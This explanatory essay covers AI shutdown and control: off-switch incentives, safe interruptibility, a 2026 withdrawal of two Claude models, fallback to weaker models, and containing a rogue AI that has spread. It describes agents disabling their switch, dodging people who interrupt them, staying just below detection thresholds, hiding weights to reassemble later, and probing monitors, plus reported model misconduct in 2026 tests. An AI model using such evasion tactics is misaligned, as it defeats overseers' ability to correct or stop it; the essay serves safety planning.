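An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues tried in a 2015 paper, as summarized by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before.

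Suppose an agent expects 2 points if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off. It gains from disabling the switch. A designer could offer it a bonus for being switched off, but if the bonus is 1 point, the agent still prefers to disable the switch, and if it is 3, the agent has a reason to get itself switched off. Only a bonus of exactly 2 makes it indifferent. An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the switch and might remove it by accident while rewriting software. Soares and colleagues found that indifference was the best their approach could achieve, whereas an uncertain agent in the off-switch game has a positive reason to keep the switch.

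Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for using a busy corridor and 8 for a longer route. Staff stop it on half of its trips through the corridor, and it earns nothing on those trips. A robot that learns from its average results values the corridor at 5 and takes the longer route, so the interruptions change its behavior even when nobody is there to stop it. In other settings, a robot could learn in the same way to avoid the people who stop it.

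Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. Their paper treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy forced on the agent. Off-policy methods, which estimate the value of the best behavior instead of the behavior that took place, can still learn the corridor's true value of 10 if the interruptions are not too frequent. Their result doesn't address an agent that already knows about the switch and plans around it.

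Even with these results, engineers still need a switch that the agent cannot reach. The results matter most when the engineers have overlooked a way to reach the switch, because an agent with no reason to disable it is less likely to look for a way to do so.

### The worldwide shutdown of two Claude models

A developer can quickly switch off a model that runs only on servers it controls. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to bar Anthropic from providing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable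 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

The episode tested what happens when a leading model suddenly becomes unavailable, although nobody had lost control of the models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and that production workflows stopped mid-task. The customers had no contractual remedy. If an agent was halfway through changing a company's records, the shutdown worked as intended but left the records in an intermediate state that nobody had checked.

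Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Customers who had prepared to use it could presumably have moved some of their work to it within minutes. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to prepare for future withdrawals by negotiating guaranteed access, running models on computers they control, and keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a backup.

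### Safe fallback to a weaker model

Under a proposal called "safe fallback", regulators would require AI providers to have a replacement ready for important uses. If a provider had evidence that a model was dangerous, it would turn the model off and send its work to a weaker model, ordinary software or human staff. The provider and its customers would plan and test the switch in advance.

Suppose a company uses an advanced model to watch for cyberattacks, and the developer learns that copies of the model may be cooperating to launch one. The developer sends the company's requests to an older model, with instructions adapted for that model, and the company calls in human security experts. The developer restores the advanced model after finding and fixing the fault.

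Supporters compare this to the backup power that regulators require in hospitals. A developer that keeps a dangerous model running earns money from every customer, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Without a rule, developers and customers may therefore invest too little in replacements. A tested replacement also makes it easier to shut the model down, because doing so no longer stops every service that depends on it. It would give the power grid in the previous section a more sensible baseline than an AI that does nothing.

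The comparison with hospital power is also weak because a generator supplies the same kind of electricity as the grid, while a weaker model may not be able to do the stronger one's job. Suppose a bank's AI reviews 10,000 suspicious payments an hour. The older model can review 7,000 equally well and the staff another 500, so 2,500 payments an hour join a queue. If the bank can safely hold 20,000 payments, the fallback works for eight hours, but the June shutdown lasted more than two weeks.

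The bank's fallback therefore doesn't provide a safe set, although eight hours may be enough to recruit more staff or stop accepting some kinds of payment.

The fallback also becomes less useful as customers let the stronger model change their systems. If it rewrites the bank's software in a way that the older, weaker model cannot follow, switching back leaves the bank with a system that no one can run. The Simplex rule would forbid the stronger model from making any change that would leave the weaker model unable to take over. This would preserve the fallback, but the bank would give up some of the improvements it was paying for. Regular drills, in which the weaker model runs the service for a day, would show whether the fallback still works.

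A weaker model may also be untrustworthy. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are less capable than Mythos 5, also attacked real companies during the 2026 tests, and the still smaller Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Models from the same developer may share training data and therefore faults. If a security flaw in the developer's servers prompted the shutdown, it may affect every model on them. A fallback from another company, or one that does not use a language model, would be less likely to fail in the same way.

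### A fallback already in use

Anthropic already switches some requests to weaker models, though it does so because of possible misuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automated checks on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The checks cover the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag a request as potentially risky cybersecurity work, such as writing code to exploit a vulnerability, the system runs it again on Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for some requests about biology or the development of advanced language models.

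The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. If someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning, the checks block the request instead of switching models. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which may reject a flagged request again.

This system shows that a provider can replace a model in the middle of a conversation and let the user continue. But it responds to individual suspicious requests, not to evidence that the model itself is out of control. A user can also return to the stronger model at any time, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency fallback. The weaker model is useful here mainly because it can do less harm with a risky request, so the system provides little evidence about whether a weaker model could keep an essential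 service running.

Preparation also depends on the customer, because companies that build their own software on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how to do this for Fable 5. Without this setup, the model returns a refusal and stops, and the company's own software has to handle the consequences.

### AI outside its developer's servers

Safe fallback assumes that the provider controls every copy of the model, so it cannot stop an AI that has copied itself to other computers or one whose developer has published its weights. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights by July 27. In a government test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded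 in six or seven. Anyone with enough computing power can run a downloaded copy, and Moonshot AI has no way to shut down every copy.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down an AI confined to data centers is relatively straightforward, but that it is unclear whether an AI that has spread beyond them can be shut down. Governments would first have to find the computers it was running on. The paper suggests stricter identity checks at the companies a rogue AI might use, such as cloud providers, banks and online job platforms.

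Finding out who is responsible is also difficult. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to attribute the attack correctly, because attribution would shape how other countries responded. Cutting power to a foreign data center could help that country if the rogue agents were running there, but it could be an act of war if they were not.

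Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined measures of last resort for an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The measures had to work quickly and, at least in principle, without other countries' help:

| Measure | What it would require | How the AI might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Buildings shield the equipment inside them |
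| Shutting down the system that translates web names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organizations, nine of them based in the US | It uses the numerical addresses directly |
| Making the largest network providers withdraw their routes | Control of nearly all of them at once, mostly outside the US | It finds routes through smaller networks |
| Disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | Action at more than 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of cables | It uses satellites and private connections |
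| Releasing another AI to remove the rogue AI or use up its computing power | A tool that nobody has built | It may be more capable than the tool |

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective in such a case. One option, detonating nuclear weapons above other countries, would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Shutting down the internet is less extreme, and disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But a shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

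These measures need more modeling than an ordinary off switch. Before using electromagnetic pulses, a government would have to know that they would hurt the AI's ability to act more than people's ability to respond. That depends on how well millions of buildings are shielded and which systems the AI can repair. Vermeer argues that nobody can learn the real effect of such an attack without carrying one out.

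There are few estimates of the cost of society-wide measures. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) estimate that a loss-of-control scenario in which 5% to 15% of electricity demand goes unmet for three months would cause $2.26 trillion in damage. This figure does not measure the cost of the response. If costs rose in proportion to the missing electricity, cutting off all power in the same area would cost about $250 billion a day. The real figure would probably be higher, because people can postpone a tenth of their electricity use much more easily than all of it.

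### Containing an AI and restoring services

Gruetzemacher proposes matching the response to the kind of incident. In an accidental loss of control, automated systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, as in a flash crash. A circuit breaker can stop them automatically and then let them restart. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against its operators. Authorities would escalate from isolating one system to shutting down networks and, in the most extreme case, power and production. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the AI could no longer act.

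The distinction matters because an adversarial AI can adapt to a known threshold. If a network disconnects automatically when an AI exceeds a set amount of computing power, a runaway program would trigger the cutoff, but an adversarial AI has a reason to stay just below it. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the system. This is sensible for a single data center, but for a national power grid a false alarm could itself be a disaster. Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic triggers for measures on that scale.

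Authorities would have to neutralize the threat before restoring services. If a government stopped an AI by disconnecting the country's networks, but copies remained on people's home computers, reconnecting the networks would restore the AI too. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that has hidden its weights in pieces across many devices, with a small program that reassembles them when news reports suggest that the emergency is over. Leaving the networks off would prevent this, but people would have to live without them. Replacing the affected equipment would be safer still but extremely expensive.

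A country cannot last long without power, so a blackout does not leave it in a safe set. Gruetzemacher warns that the most extreme shutdowns could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. To prepare society for them, Gruetzemacher proposes measures such as food reserves and a power grid that can run in separate parts. Officials may also be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they expect people to survive it.

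### Limits on the length of autonomous action

All the measures above require someone to notice that something is wrong. Osogami instead proposes that a regulator set a maximum number of actions an agent may take before a human has to intervene, even if nothing seems wrong.

Nobody can list the states of the world that might lead to a global catastrophe, and an agent sees only a small part of the world. Its possible actions are easier to list because designers choose them and software can count them. Osogami therefore judges a sequence of actions without considering its starting state.

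In the simplest version, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low risk. Sequences of T actions are assumed to carry a low risk, because one more action makes only a small difference. Regulators would need new evidence about sequences of T actions before allowing T + 1. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it.

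Strong evidence is hard to obtain because there are so many possible sequences of actions. An agent with ten possible actions has 100,000 sequences of five actions and 10 billion of ten. Testers can try only a tiny share of them, and a capable agent may choose one that nobody has tried. The rule also depends on risk growing gradually, but one more action can increase the risk sharply if it publishes a file or deletes the only copy of a database.

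Osogami proposes excluding actions that are dangerous on their own, and not using agents whose list of actions is too open-ended to check. This would rule out many current coding agents, because a single action lets them run any command. For narrower agents, the limit would address harm that builds up over many ordinary steps.

In Claude Mythos 5's 2026 run, a limit of 50 actions between human reviews would have brought in a person after the model had reached the internet but before it decided to upload a malicious package. That person would still have had to notice the real web addresses in the record. The limit would also have required 27 more reviews before the model published the package at around action 1,400, and reviewers who approve one harmless record after another may stop reading carefully.

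Frequent reviews also make an agent much slower. An agent that takes ten actions a second would reach a limit of 100 actions every ten seconds. Osogami accepts that the proposal would slow the spread of autonomous agents and says this is intentional. Regulators could count only actions with outside effects, such as sending a message, and ignore the agent's internal reasoning. This would reduce interruptions, but an agent might then carry out a long private search, of the kind that finds a monitor's mistakes, before taking a single outside action.

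Several agents can also divide a long task between them so that none exceeds its own limit. Osogami proposes counting their connected actions together, which is possible if one program coordinates the agents. There is no solution yet for agents that affect one another by chance, as trading programs do.

The limit still has to be enforceable. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and have a goal that includes finishing or shutting down within the limit. The backup would then depend on the task policy it is meant to back up. A counter in separate software would be safer because it could block action T + 1 whatever the agent's goal. The counter could not guarantee that action T was a good place to stop, so an agent moving a database would need to reserve its last few actions for leaving the database in a usable state.
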